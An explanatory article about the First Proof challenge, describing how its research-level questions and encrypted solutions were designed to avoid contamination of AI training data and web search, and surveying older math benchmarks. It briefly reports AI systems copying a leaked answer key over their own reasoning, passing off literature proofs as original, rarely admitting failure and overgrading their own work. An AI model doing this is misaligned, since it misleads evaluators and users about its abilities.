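# How the First Proof mathematics challenge was designed to keep its answers out of AI systems' reach

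## What was the First Proof challenge, and what was it meant to prevent?

First Proof is a test of how well artificial intelligence can do research mathematics. Eleven mathematicians launched it on 5 February 2026 by posting ten questions from their own unpublished work. They had already solved all ten, and they posted encrypted solutions to be unlocked about a week later. Until then, anyone with an AI system could try the questions. The mathematicians had in mind large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which learn from an enormous amount of text and answer a typed question with new text.

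The authors are Mohammed Abouzaid, Andrew Blumberg, Martin Hairer, Joe Kileel, Tamara Kolda, Paul Nelson, Daniel Spielman, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward, Shmuel Weinberger and Lauren Williams. Hairer won the 2014 Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Kolda runs a consultancy, and most of the others work at universities. None of them had ties to AI companies, according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times interview.

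First Proof acknowledges that commercial AI systems are already useful to mathematicians, but says it is unclear how well they work without an expert's help. An expert can suggest an approach, point out the step that fails and ask for a repair, or pick the one good attempt out of twenty, and the finished proof may show no trace of that help.

The existing evidence did little to settle this, partly because of where it came from. In *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (Howlett, 2026), Spielman said that nearly all the papers about people using LLMs come from the companies that make them, and that the effect is "a bit of an advertisement". AI companies also occasionally pay mathematicians about $5,000 for each test problem they write. Abouzaid told The Star that he turned down one such invitation in April 2025 because he thought the effort should be broader, independent and public.

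The simplest way to exclude expert help is to run a system one-shot, which means giving it the question once and taking its first answer, with no further prompting. The authors tested their own questions this way on two systems just before the release. The rules barred everyone else from adding human mathematical input, Scientific American reported after the week ended. But Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) wrote in *First Proof Second Batch*, their report on the next round, that they had enforced no rules on how people worked with the first ten questions.

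### The ten questions

Ten of the eleven authors supplied one question each, and Ward supplied none. (Both Scientific American and the New York Times reported that all eleven contributed.)

| No. | Author | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Martin Hairer | Stochastic analysis |
| 2 | Paul Nelson | Representation theory |
| 3 | Lauren Williams | Algebraic combinatorics |
| 4 | Nikhil Srivastava | Polynomials with real roots (finite free probability) |
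| 5 | Andrew Blumberg | Algebraic topology |
| 6 | Daniel Spielman | Spectral graph theory |
| 7 | Shmuel Weinberger | Lattices in Lie groups |
| 8 | Mohammed Abouzaid | Symplectic geometry |
| 9 | Joe Kileel | Tensor analysis |
| 10 | Tamara Kolda | Numerical linear algebra |

Howlett describes the questions as lemmas, which are smaller statements that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem. Mathematicians produce lemmas constantly but seldom publish one as a separate paper. Lemmas suited the challenge because they are real research and a fair number sit in drafts that only a small group has read.

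Hairer's question, for example, concerns a model from quantum field theory that assigns probabilities to very rough random fields in a three-dimensional box. The question is whether such a field still has the same events of probability zero after a fixed smooth function is added to it. Hairer's answer is no, in the strongest possible sense, because some event has probability one for the original field and probability zero for the shifted field. His proof constructs such an event. He takes a cubic expression in the field, computes it at finer and finer resolution N, and divides by a power of log N, with an exponent between one half and one. For the original field, the result tends to zero. For the shifted field, the smooth function adds a term that grows at least as fast as log N, so the result diverges.

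A coin toss would get the bare yes-or-no answer right half the time. A quick heuristic argument also points to "no", but Hairer's write-up gives two separate reasons why it fails as a proof. First Proof asks for a proof, meaning a chain of logical steps from accepted facts to the claim, complete enough that another specialist can check each one. Judging an attempt therefore takes an expert's time, and a correct answer at the end of a broken argument counts for very little.

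### Which part of research the test covers

In the interview that The Star reprinted, Williams divided mathematical research into three parts: coming up with a big question to guide the field; developing a framework that breaks it into smaller, more tractable questions; and answering those questions and proving the answers correct. First Proof tests only the proving. Williams's reason was that an expert can assess the answer to a small, well-defined question, but nobody has a good way to score an AI system's big question or framework.

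This leaves out a lot. Abouzaid said in the same interview that the key step in modern research is often identifying the motivating question and the direction from which to approach it, and he placed mathematical creativity in that early work. Mathematicians even judge a solved problem by the new questions it raises, so settling a conjecture can disappoint them if it closes a subject down. By June the organisers still had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure the discovery of good conjectures and definitions, which Abouzaid and colleagues rated at least as important as proving.

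A solver of a First Proof question also knows something a researcher normally doesn't, which is that somebody has already found the right statement and proved it in at most five pages. A perfect score would therefore mean that a system can carry out steps a mathematician has marked out for it, which is narrower than doing research. That would still be useful, because lemmas make up much of mathematicians' daily work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had no part in the project, told Howlett that he expected AI to affect mathematics in 2026 mostly through that daily work and not through big open problems.

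### An experiment before a benchmark

The name comes from baking as well as mathematics. In baking, the first proof is the stage when the whole batch of dough ferments, before the baker divides and shapes it. The authors similarly wanted to release the first ten questions, let the mathematical community explore, and then use what people had learned to shape a stricter test.

Abouzaid and colleagues call the February round an "informal collaborative experiment" and reserve the word "benchmark" for the second round. A benchmark has fixed tasks, rules and grading, so that different systems' scores can be compared. In February the tasks were fixed, but participants ran their own systems as they liked and the organisers did not grade the results. This limits what anyone can conclude from that round about which AI system is better. The precautions against leaked answers, however, were in place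 from the start.

The main dates are these:

- **Early December 2025.** The group held an organising meeting at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley.
- **5 February 2026.** The authors released the ten questions and the encrypted solutions.
- **13 February 2026, 11:59 pm Pacific time.** The solutions became readable.
- **March 2026.** The authors posted a second version of their paper, with the solutions and their comments on the AI attempts from their own trial runs.
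- **June and October 2026.** The organisers published the results of a second and a third round, or batch. After the October results First Proof (2026) scheduled the next batch for the first half of January 2027.

### Contamination, by memory and by search

The precautions were meant to prevent contamination, which is the presence of a test's questions or answers, or something very close to them, in an AI system's training data or in material the system can look up. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have no unified definition, and many use the word only for test material in the training data. The broader sense is the useful one for First Proof because an answer can reach a system through training or lookup, and each route needs its own defence.

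The first route is memory. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and if a test's solutions are in that text, the model may reproduce them. Better models are not necessarily less prone to this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes a machine-translation study in which larger models were more sensitive to such contamination than smaller ones. The survey also reports experiments in which altered copies of test items, with parts masked or noise added, raised scores almost as much as exact copies did. This is a problem in mathematics because even an unpublished question can resemble a published theorem so closely that the theorem's proof carries over with small changes.

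Every model has a training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting web data to train it. A question that first appears after that date cannot be in the data, so the model cannot have memorized it from there.

The second route, search, has no such limit. A system that browses the web during the test can find whatever is online at that moment, including pages posted after the test came out. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and on two other question sets, and logged every page the agents retrieved. Each agent found a copy of the *Exam* with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, while working on between 80 and 86 of the questions. In one logged case, an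 agent worked out its own answer, then found the answer key and chose the key's answer.

Agents scored higher on the leaked questions, by over 10 percentage points for one and 20 for another. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. They also tried limiting searches to pages older than the test. Scores dropped on two of the three question sets, which suggests that material posted after the test's release had been helping, although Perplexity's date filter misses some pages. On the third set, graduate-level science questions, searching made hardly any difference to overall scores.

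Older tests leak more of their answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied six sets of medical questions and found that an agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one early set. Once it had read a page with the answer, it was right about 97% of the time on that set. The effect on total scores was much smaller, at most about 4%, presumably because the agent would have got many of those questions right anyway.

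Even four percent matters, because First Proof has only ten questions and a single leaked solution would move a system's score by ten percentage points. Copying a First Proof solution would mean reproducing an argument of several pages, whereas the medical tests mostly require choosing an option. Copying an argument is less mechanical, but it happens. Howlett reports that LLMs seem prone to finding forgotten proofs in the literature and presenting them as original, and that one recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math turned out to be a disguised literature search result.

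An organiser could block the second route by switching off web access, but the test would then measure a weaker tool than the one people use. Wang and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 4 model, whose score on *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 25.4% to 38.6% when it could browse. Some of that kind of gain is legitimate, because mathematicians look things up too, and forbidding it would make the test less like real research. But using questions that are new to the training data helps less as systems rely more on browsing.

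First Proof let AI systems search the web but tried to keep the answers off it. Kolda told The Star's interviewer that the aim was to find out how far AI can go "beyond its training data and the existing solutions it finds online". To keep the answers out of training data, the authors used questions that they had not shared publicly before 5 February. However, a note with a very short sketch of the proof for Hairer's question had been on his homepage for some time, where developers could collect it for training and AI systems could find it by browsing. To keep systems from finding the solutions online, the authors encrypted them while people were trying the questions. Sutherland's praise for the problems as brand-new and in no model's training data concerns only the first of these precautions. The solutions have been on the open web since the night of 13 February, so browsing systems can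 now find them and developers can use them to train new models.

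## Why were olympiad and textbook problems not good enough?

Before First Proof, most tests of AI on mathematics took their problems from contests, school exercises or textbooks. In the paper that launched the challenge, Abouzaid and colleagues call contest questions "an artificial domain", far from what researchers do. The older tests also have public solutions, so a good score may come from memory as well as skill. By 2026 the best systems were getting nearly full marks on several of these tests, which made it hard to tell which system was ahead.

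### How the tests work

Most of these benchmarks are public lists of problems with short, known answers. A program marks each reply by comparing its final number with the right one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard school-level example, GSM8K, when even the largest language models did badly on it. One of its word problems asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends two friends a 3-page letter twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Developers may train their models on 7,473 of the problems and should keep the other 1,319 for testing, but all of them are on the web with their answers. By mid-2024, top models were scoring above 95%.

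The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, is a harder test with 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 problems and 97% on HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. A numerical answer is easy to mark but shows little about the reasoning behind it. A system can reach it by spotting a pattern in small cases or by trying possibilities until one fits, without any argument for why the answer must be right.

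Tests built from textbook problems can require more than a numerical answer. *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) contains 371 problems, mostly from popular undergraduate textbooks on subjects such as analysis, algebra and topology. Each comes with a proof in ordinary language and a version of the statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A system has to translate the statement into Lean or prove it there, so guessing a final answer doesn't help. But the ordinary-language proofs were published with the problems, and the textbooks have been in circulation for much longer.

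The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each require full written proofs for six problems over two days. Human judges grade each proof out of seven points. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO.

### How memorized questions inflate a score

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a system can solve half of all questions of that kind without having seen the answers. Its training data included 20 of the 100 with their answers, and it reproduces those 20 correctly. It also solves half of the other 80, so it scores 20 + 40 = 60%. Memorization raises its score by 10 points rather than 20 because it would have solved about ten of the memorized questions anyway.

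If *s* is the true skill and *m* is the memorized share of the test, the observed score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*, which exceeds the true skill by *m*(1 − *s*). With the same 20 leaked questions, a system with a true skill of 10% would score 28%, while one with a true skill of 90% would score 92%. Leaks therefore inflate the scores of weak systems most, and they can reverse a ranking. The system in the example would outscore an uncontaminated one with a true skill of 58%. Leaks also distort scores on hard tests more than on easy ones, which is a reason to worry about them when testing with research questions.

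The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest and that the system recalls all of them perfectly. Developers rarely publish their training data, so people outside the company usually don't know *m*. Researchers instead estimate the inflation by comparing a model's score on the old questions with its score on new ones of the same difficulty.

### Rebuilding the old tests

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made this comparison for GSM8K. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. A second person then solved each draft without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the drafts on which the two answers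 differed, about a third.

The comparison depends on the new set, GSM1k, being as hard as GSM8K, so the team tested this. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, against 4.1 from GSM8K, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

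Newer models often did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models showed a drop at almost every size. Models more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which points to memorization, although the correlation was loose. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems. If memorization alone caused that loss, the formula above implies that Phi-2 had memorized roughly an eighth of GSM8K.

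The strongest models of 2024 showed hardly any drop. Their developers may have filtered the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Either way, a contaminated model can still be a good one. The team kept GSM1k private at first and promised to publish it by June 2025. Testing commercial models still meant sending them the questions, so the team held back a few unused problems in case the others leaked.

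*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test. Anyone who can solve one version should be able to solve the others. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored on the original questions at the high side of their range across the 50 versions. If the original were just another version, about half the models should have scored above their own average on it.

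Mirzadeh and colleagues offer contamination as one explanation. Another is that the original numbers happened to be easy, which would help all 25 models, though the team kept the new numbers in similar ranges to limit this. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Some models' scores barely dropped, including those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Scores also varied between versions of the test, and the best and worst for Google's Gemma2-9B were more than 12% apart.

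The same paper is known for a much bigger effect, a drop of up to 65% when the team added an irrelevant detail to each question. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days and five of them are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. The drop is weaker evidence of contamination, because a model that has learned to use every number in a question would make the same mistake on a problem it had never seen.

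Neither team could see what the models had trained on. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) avoids that problem by training models from scratch with known amounts of leaked material. The researchers used MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions, and changed either only the wording or only the numbers. In both cases, the scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test, however much of it had leaked, so the whole gain came from memory. But these models were tiny, with at most 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and had little mathematical skill. A large model might learn a method from a leaked solution and apply it to the altered problem.

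Leaked test material remains common in small downloadable models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026) measured signs of memorized text in four of them. Their contamination scores on MATH ranged from 26% to 71%, compared with about 15% for an older reference model. Since even the reference model scored above zero, these figures are better read as a ranking than as the exact share of problems memorized. Every model scored 0% on a lightly altered version of GSM8K, which suggests that the measure picks up exact wording.

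*QEDBench* (2026), a set of 272 university-level proof problems, provides evidence on the other side. Researchers used an OpenAI search tool to look for published solutions and got confident verdicts on 214 problems, of which 88 had a solution online and 126 did not. Five models passed the problems with online solutions only about one percentage point more often, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. The researchers attribute this to the long arguments the problems require and to strict marking of answers stitched together from fragments. The search may have missed some solutions, and the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty. Still, these problems are closer to First Proof's than school arithmetic is, and the result suggests that a leaked proof raises scores less reliably than a leaked numerical answer.

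### Using each year's new contests

Yearly contests supply new problems, so nobody has to rebuild a test. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran more than 50 models on 162 problems, mostly from contests held in 2025. They tested the models available at the time within hours or days of each contest, too soon for a developer to have trained them on the problems. Models released later could have been trained on them. GPT-5, which had the highest average on the four contests with numerical answers, came out in August, months after those contests.

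The team also compared scores on the AIME of 2024, which had been online for a year, with scores on the AIME of 2025. One year's contest can be easier than another's, so they used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. The score that put a student in the top 1% in 2024 should represent the same skill as the score that did so in 2025, and likewise for every other rank. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 problems than expected from the human results, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40% better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, probably because that contest is less famous and less of it ends up in training data. Developers may also have used AIME 2024 to choose between versions of a model, which can raise the score even if the model hasn't memorized any text.

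A new contest can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found that 8 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025 and one of the 30 from HMMT had already appeared online in similar form. These were mostly easy problems and did not change the overall results, but they got in even though the organisers had presumably tried to avoid repeats.

In spring 2025, the same models that did well on contests that only required numerical answers did very badly when experts graded their full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of that year's USAMO, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times, and two judges graded every solution. All the judges had either been on their country's IMO team or reached the final stage of selection. Seven of the 11 models scored under 5%. The best,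 a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42.

Part of this gap clearly comes from the marking, though the USAMO is also harder than the AIME. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly found that the answer was all even numbers but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. The models also almost never reported that they had failed. Having models do the marking did not help, since o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while human judges gave them 0.9.

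The results also show how quickly a contest stops being a clean test, since models released after the problems may have seen them. The top model came out two months after the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was second with about 25%. Petrov and colleagues count it as released before the problems, but *Beyond Benchmarks* uses a stricter count and puts the best score by an earlier model at just below 5%.

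By the 2026 contest, this weakness had largely disappeared. GPT-5.5 scored 98% and the slightly older GPT-5.4 scored 95%, and GPT-5.4's marking agreed closely with that of the human judges. Other models were still unreliable markers. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 66% on the USAMO, while people gave it 47%.

### The olympiad gold medals

Olympiad organisers keep their problems secret until the contest starts, so a system that tries them soon afterwards faces new questions. The best-known AI results in mathematics before First Proof came from olympiads. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal score. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, had confirmed Google's score and that IMO graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.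 About a tenth of the human contestants won gold, and five had full marks. OpenAI's system was a general-purpose reasoning model, according to the company's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

Memorized solutions cannot explain those two results, but outsiders could not examine the systems that produced them. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that some mathematicians were cautious because the companies had disclosed so little about how their models worked. Publicly available models did much worse. Balunovic and colleagues ran six of them on the same problems, having each model generate 32 proofs per problem and select the one it judged best. GPT-5 came first with 38%, three points short of a bronze medal. A judge who reviewed some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the selection.

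A year later, the IMO had also become too easy to separate the best systems. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, scored all 42 points with its model dots-note-3.0 (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had one. Companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit their solutions by a deadline (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026). Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned all human intervention and that it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking.

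### What a fresh contest problem still lacks

Olympiad problems stay secret only until the day of the contest. The USAMO publishes no official solutions, so Petrov and colleagues based their marking schemes largely on solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forums for contest enthusiasts, after checking them. A system with web access could have read the same pages. Getting a clean result from a contest therefore requires testing within hours or turning off web search. First Proof needed a longer testing period because it was meant to include the public and allow systems to search the web.

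Contest problems are also a special kind of mathematics, chosen so that a gifted teenager can solve each one in about an hour and a half using a fairly small set of standard techniques. Contestants know that each problem has a short solution, usually with a clever step. The IMO has run since 1959, so a model can train on decades of problems that call for the same kind of cleverness. First Proof's solutions are short too, but they can draw on any part of a specialist literature. A solver needs graduate-level probability just to understand Hairer's question.

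Olympiad problems also often give the contestant a true statement to prove. The first problem of the 2025 USAMO, for example, asks contestants to prove that a certain number exists. Eight of the ten First Proof questions ask whether something is true or possible, so a solver first has to decide which way to argue. Skill at proving true statements does not guarantee skill at deciding whether a statement is true. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test called BrokenArXiv, which takes statements from recent research papers, alters them so that they are false, and asks models to prove them. A model passes if it points out the error or says that it has no proof. GPT-5.4 passed 38% of the time, although it scored 95% on the USAMO. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, and most of the other models passed less than 20% of the time.

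A high olympiad score is good evidence that a system can solve hard, self-contained problems, but it doesn't show how well the system would do on a lemma from a mathematician's draft. Howlett made the same objection to counting Gemini's gold medal as a research result. First Proof's organisers tested research lemmas directly, which has serious drawbacks. A program cannot mark the answers, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year. Publishing the questions also means that nobody can use them again for a clean test. FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-written problems, avoids this last problem by keeping most of its questions private.

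In return, Abouzaid and colleagues say, First Proof is the first test they know of to combine questions from current research, answers that had never been public, questions that everyone can read, and unrestricted web access for the AI systems. The main differences from the older tests are these:

| | GSM8K | AIME | USAMO and IMO | ProofNet | First Proof, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
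| **Source of the question** | School-style problems written for the test | Written for a yearly contest | Written for a yearly contest | Mostly undergraduate textbooks | Lemmas from the authors' unpublished research |
| **Who knows the answer** | Anyone who looks it up | The organisers until contest day, then anyone | The organisers until contest day, then anyone | Anyone who looks it up | The authors and any collaborators until 13 February, then anyone |
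| **Form of the answer** | One number | A whole number from 0 to 999 | A written proof | A statement or proof in Lean | A written proof, about five pages at most |
| **Grading** | A program compares numbers | A program compares numbers | Human judges, up to 7 points per problem | Lean checks the proofs | Human experts, with no set marking scheme |
| **Reuse** | Same questions since 2021 | New questions each year, but old ones stay in use as benchmarks | New questions each year, but old ones stay in use as benchmarks | Same questions since 2023 | None; each batch has new questions |
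| **Number of items** | 1,319 for testing | 30 a year | 6 a year each | 371 | 10 |

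## How were the ten questions chosen, solved and tried out in advance?

Abouzaid and colleagues' main rule was that a good test question should have come up naturally in a mathematician's own research, that the mathematician should since have solved it, and that it should not yet be on the internet. Such questions are realistic, have known answers and leave an AI system no text to copy, but they are very rare.

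### Where the questions came from

People who write test problems often start from a solution or a trick and build the problem around it. Mathematicians instead run into a research lemma because a larger proof depends on it, and it may be awkward to prove or need a tool from another field. In the interview that The Star reprinted, Hairer said that LLMs had become quite good at made-up problems, but that he had not seen one come up with a genuinely new idea.

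In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*, Howlett writes that each author took a lemma from an upcoming paper before putting that paper online. This fits most of the ten questions. For example, Nelson's question comes from forthcoming work with Subhajit Jana, and Blumberg's solution is an excerpt from a paper with Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson. Spielman's lemma is about ten years older. He proved it while working on a 2015 paper about solving large systems of linear equations, but he and his co-authors left it out because the main results didn't need it.

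Because the author has already solved the question, the organisers know that it can be solved and roughly how long the proof is. The author also knows where the difficulty lies. For example, Weinberger could reject a whole family of AI proofs of question 7 at once. They relied on only two properties of the space, and he knew of a construction by the mathematician Fowler that has both properties but could not exist if the proofs were correct.

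A question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples, however, so a correct answer need not match the author's. According to Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?*, the group also wondered whether a model might spot something the mathematicians had missed. This happened with Kolda's question, where the best AI answer needed less computation than her own.

Abouzaid and colleagues say that the answers had never appeared online, in talks or in any other public forum. Eleven people from outside the team co-authored seven of the ten solutions, so secrecy also depended on them. It probably delayed some papers, since nobody could post a paper containing one of the answers before 13 February. Williams and her co-author Houcine Ben Dali had put their answer in a preprint by mid-March.

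Suitable questions are therefore scarce. If a mathematician solves only a few a year, and each one normally stops qualifying when the paper goes online, a group of eleven will have few available at any time. The team started with twenty candidates, nearly two per person.

### From twenty candidates to ten

Over a few weeks the team tried roughly 20 questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro, moving to GPT-5.2 Pro when it became available. Abouzaid and colleagues list four criteria for the final selection:

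- The AI systems had not turned up an existing answer that the authors didn't know about.
- A one-page statement was enough for the systems to restate the question in their own words before starting to answer it.
- The question's authors agreed to release a human proof of the required length by the required date.
- No member of the team contributed more than one question.

The check for existing answers used the AI systems as search tools. Mathematicians can miss a published result, especially one from another field with different terminology, and a system trained on much of the literature may find it. But the check could only catch what the systems found and cited, so it could miss an answer that used a published idea without naming the source, as later happened with an answer to question 10.

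Asking a system to restate the question is a fairly weak test of whether the wording is clear. Nelson's question asks for a single function that works for every member of a large family. In some trial runs the AI system chose a different function for each member, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how two versions of a Google DeepMind agent handled the ten questions. In Blumberg's question, one version read the term "slice filtration" in an outdated sense and so answered a different question. The experts who reviewed the answers thought the wording was ambiguous.

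Each proof had to be about five pages long because of the technical limitations of the AI systems then available to the public. The authors could have asked for the main theorems of their papers, but they thought those were beyond the systems, and a test that every system fails reveals little about the limits of their ability. As a result, many of the questions are not important enough to publish on their own. Choosing a lemma also took work, because it had to be crucial to the larger paper but understandable without it.

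Feng and colleagues point out that Weinberger had presented question 7 as an open problem in his 2022 book. It asks whether a uniform lattice, a type of infinite symmetry group, can be the fundamental group of a particular kind of closed manifold. Fowler had shown in his doctoral thesis that it cannot if the group has an element of odd order, meaning a symmetry that returns everything to its starting place after an odd number of repetitions. That left elements of order two, for which Weinberger, Sylvain Cappell and Min Yan proved that the answer is the same. Their proof takes only about a page, though it draws on several deep earlier theorems. The question had therefore been in print for over three years, but nobody had published an answer.

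Question 10 asks for an explanation of an algorithm rather than the proof of a lemma. Kolda gives a large system of equations that comes up when fitting a model to a table of data with missing entries. She says that a standard method takes time proportional to *n*³*r*³, where *n* and *r* describe the size of the problem, and asks how a particular iterative method could solve the system faster. A good answer has to describe the method, justify it and count the operations. The question is realistic applied mathematics, but it has no single right answer, and correct answers can differ in quality.

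The limit of one question per person gave the set a wide range of fields, but it also left nearly every field with only one question. A failure on question 8, which is in symplectic geometry, could therefore reflect a weakness in that field or just a hard question.

### Question 4, worked through

Srivastava's question is about polynomials whose roots are all real numbers, and its simplest case can be tried by hand. An operation called the finite free convolution combines two such polynomials, *p* and *q*, both of degree *n* and with leading coefficient 1, into a third polynomial of degree *n*, *r*. Each way of pairing off the roots of *p* with the roots of *q* gives a polynomial whose roots are the sums of the pairs, and *r* can be computed by averaging these polynomials over all possible pairings.

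Suppose *p* has roots 0 and 2, and *q* has roots 0 and 4. There are two ways to pair them:

- 0 with 0 and 2 with 4 gives the sums 0 and 6, so the polynomial is *x*² − 6*x*.
- 0 with 4 and 2 with 0 gives the sums 4 and 2, so the polynomial is *x*² − 6*x* + 8.

The average is *r* = *x*² − 6*x* + 4, which has roots 3 + √5 and 3 − √5.

The question also uses a quantity Φ, which is large when roots are close together. Each root's contribution to Φ is found by subtracting each of the other roots from it, adding the reciprocals of these differences, and squaring the total. Φ is the sum of these contributions. If a polynomial has two roots, a distance *d* apart, each contributes 1/*d*², so Φ = 2/*d*² and 1/Φ = *d*²/2.

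Srivastava asks whether 1/Φ for *r* is always at least as large as 1/Φ for *p* plus 1/Φ for *q*. In the example:

| Polynomial | Distance between roots | 1/Φ |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 2 | 4/2 = 2 |
| *q* | 4 | 16/2 = 8 |
| *r* | 2√5 | 20/2 = 10 |

Since 2 + 8 = 10, the two sides are equal, as they are for every pair of quadratics. The squared distance between the roots of *x*² + *ax* + *b* is *a*² − 4*b*. Combining this polynomial with *x*² + *cx* + *d* gives *x*² + (*a* + *c*)*x* + (*b* + *d* + *ac*/2). The squared distance between the roots of the result is (*a*² − 4*b*) + (*c*² − 4*d*), the sum of the squared distances for the two original polynomials.

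When the polynomials have three roots, the two sides of the inequality can differ. If *p* has roots −3, 1 and 2 and *q* has roots −2, −1 and 3, then *r* is *x*³ − 14*x*. 1/Φ is about 0.45 for each of *p* and *q* and about 3.1 for *r*, so the inequality holds by a wide margin.

Anyone can program a computer to run this check on thousands of random polynomials. The program would never find a failure, so the person running it could confidently answer "yes". That answer is correct, but it would show very little about mathematical ability. Only a proof covers every degree and choice of roots, so the check also could not rule out a rare counterexample among polynomials of degree 50.

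D. Shlyakhtenko had conjectured the inequality, and Srivastava proved it with Jorge Garza Vargas and Zack Stier. They imagine the roots of each polynomial moving along the number line. The velocity of each root is the sum of reciprocals from the definition of Φ, so Φ is the squared length of the list of velocities. If the roots of *p* move at *a* times this velocity and those of *q* at *b* times, then the roots of *r* move at *a* + *b* times theirs. The hard part is showing that combining the polynomials never makes the motion larger, in the sense that

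(*a* + *b*)² Φ(*r*) ≤ *a*² Φ(*p*) + *b*² Φ(*q*).

They use a known theorem about convexity for this. Setting *a* = 1/Φ(*p*) and *b* = 1/Φ(*q*) then turns the right-hand side into *a* + *b*, and rearranging gives 1/Φ(*r*) ≥ *a* + *b*, the inequality in the question.

ChatGPT 5.2 Pro made the only attempt at degree four and above in the team's trials. It spent three pages on standard facts and planned to imitate a classical proof about sums of random variables, which is also the model for the last step of the human proof. Instead of proving the hard part, it made a false claim about how to compute Φ for *r*, then asserted without details that the rest would follow. Srivastava adds that the plan could not have worked because the inequality fails for some polynomials whose roots are not all real, and the attempt never used the fact that the roots are real.

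### Handing the questions to AI companies

Without trying the questions out in advance, the organisers could not easily find out whether an AI system would understand a question or already had access to an answer. But the systems ran on Google's and OpenAI's computers, so each trial gave a question to a company whose products the challenge would test.

Abouzaid and colleagues switched off the setting that lets the companies use chats to train and improve their models. They also asked each question without follow-up and did not rerun any queries. They said they did this to have a clear protocol, but it also helped with secrecy, because a mathematician who keeps asking for corrections reveals parts of the solution, such as which step is wrong or which approach looks promising.

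Even with training switched off, Google kept each chat for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As the authors read the terms of service, OpenAI can keep a chat for longer once it has removed the link to the user's identity, and Google can keep a chat for up to three years if its human reviewers have looked at it. For questions tried on 4 February, OpenAI's normal period ran until early March, well after the solutions came out. For the second round, the organisers used a service that promised to keep nothing.

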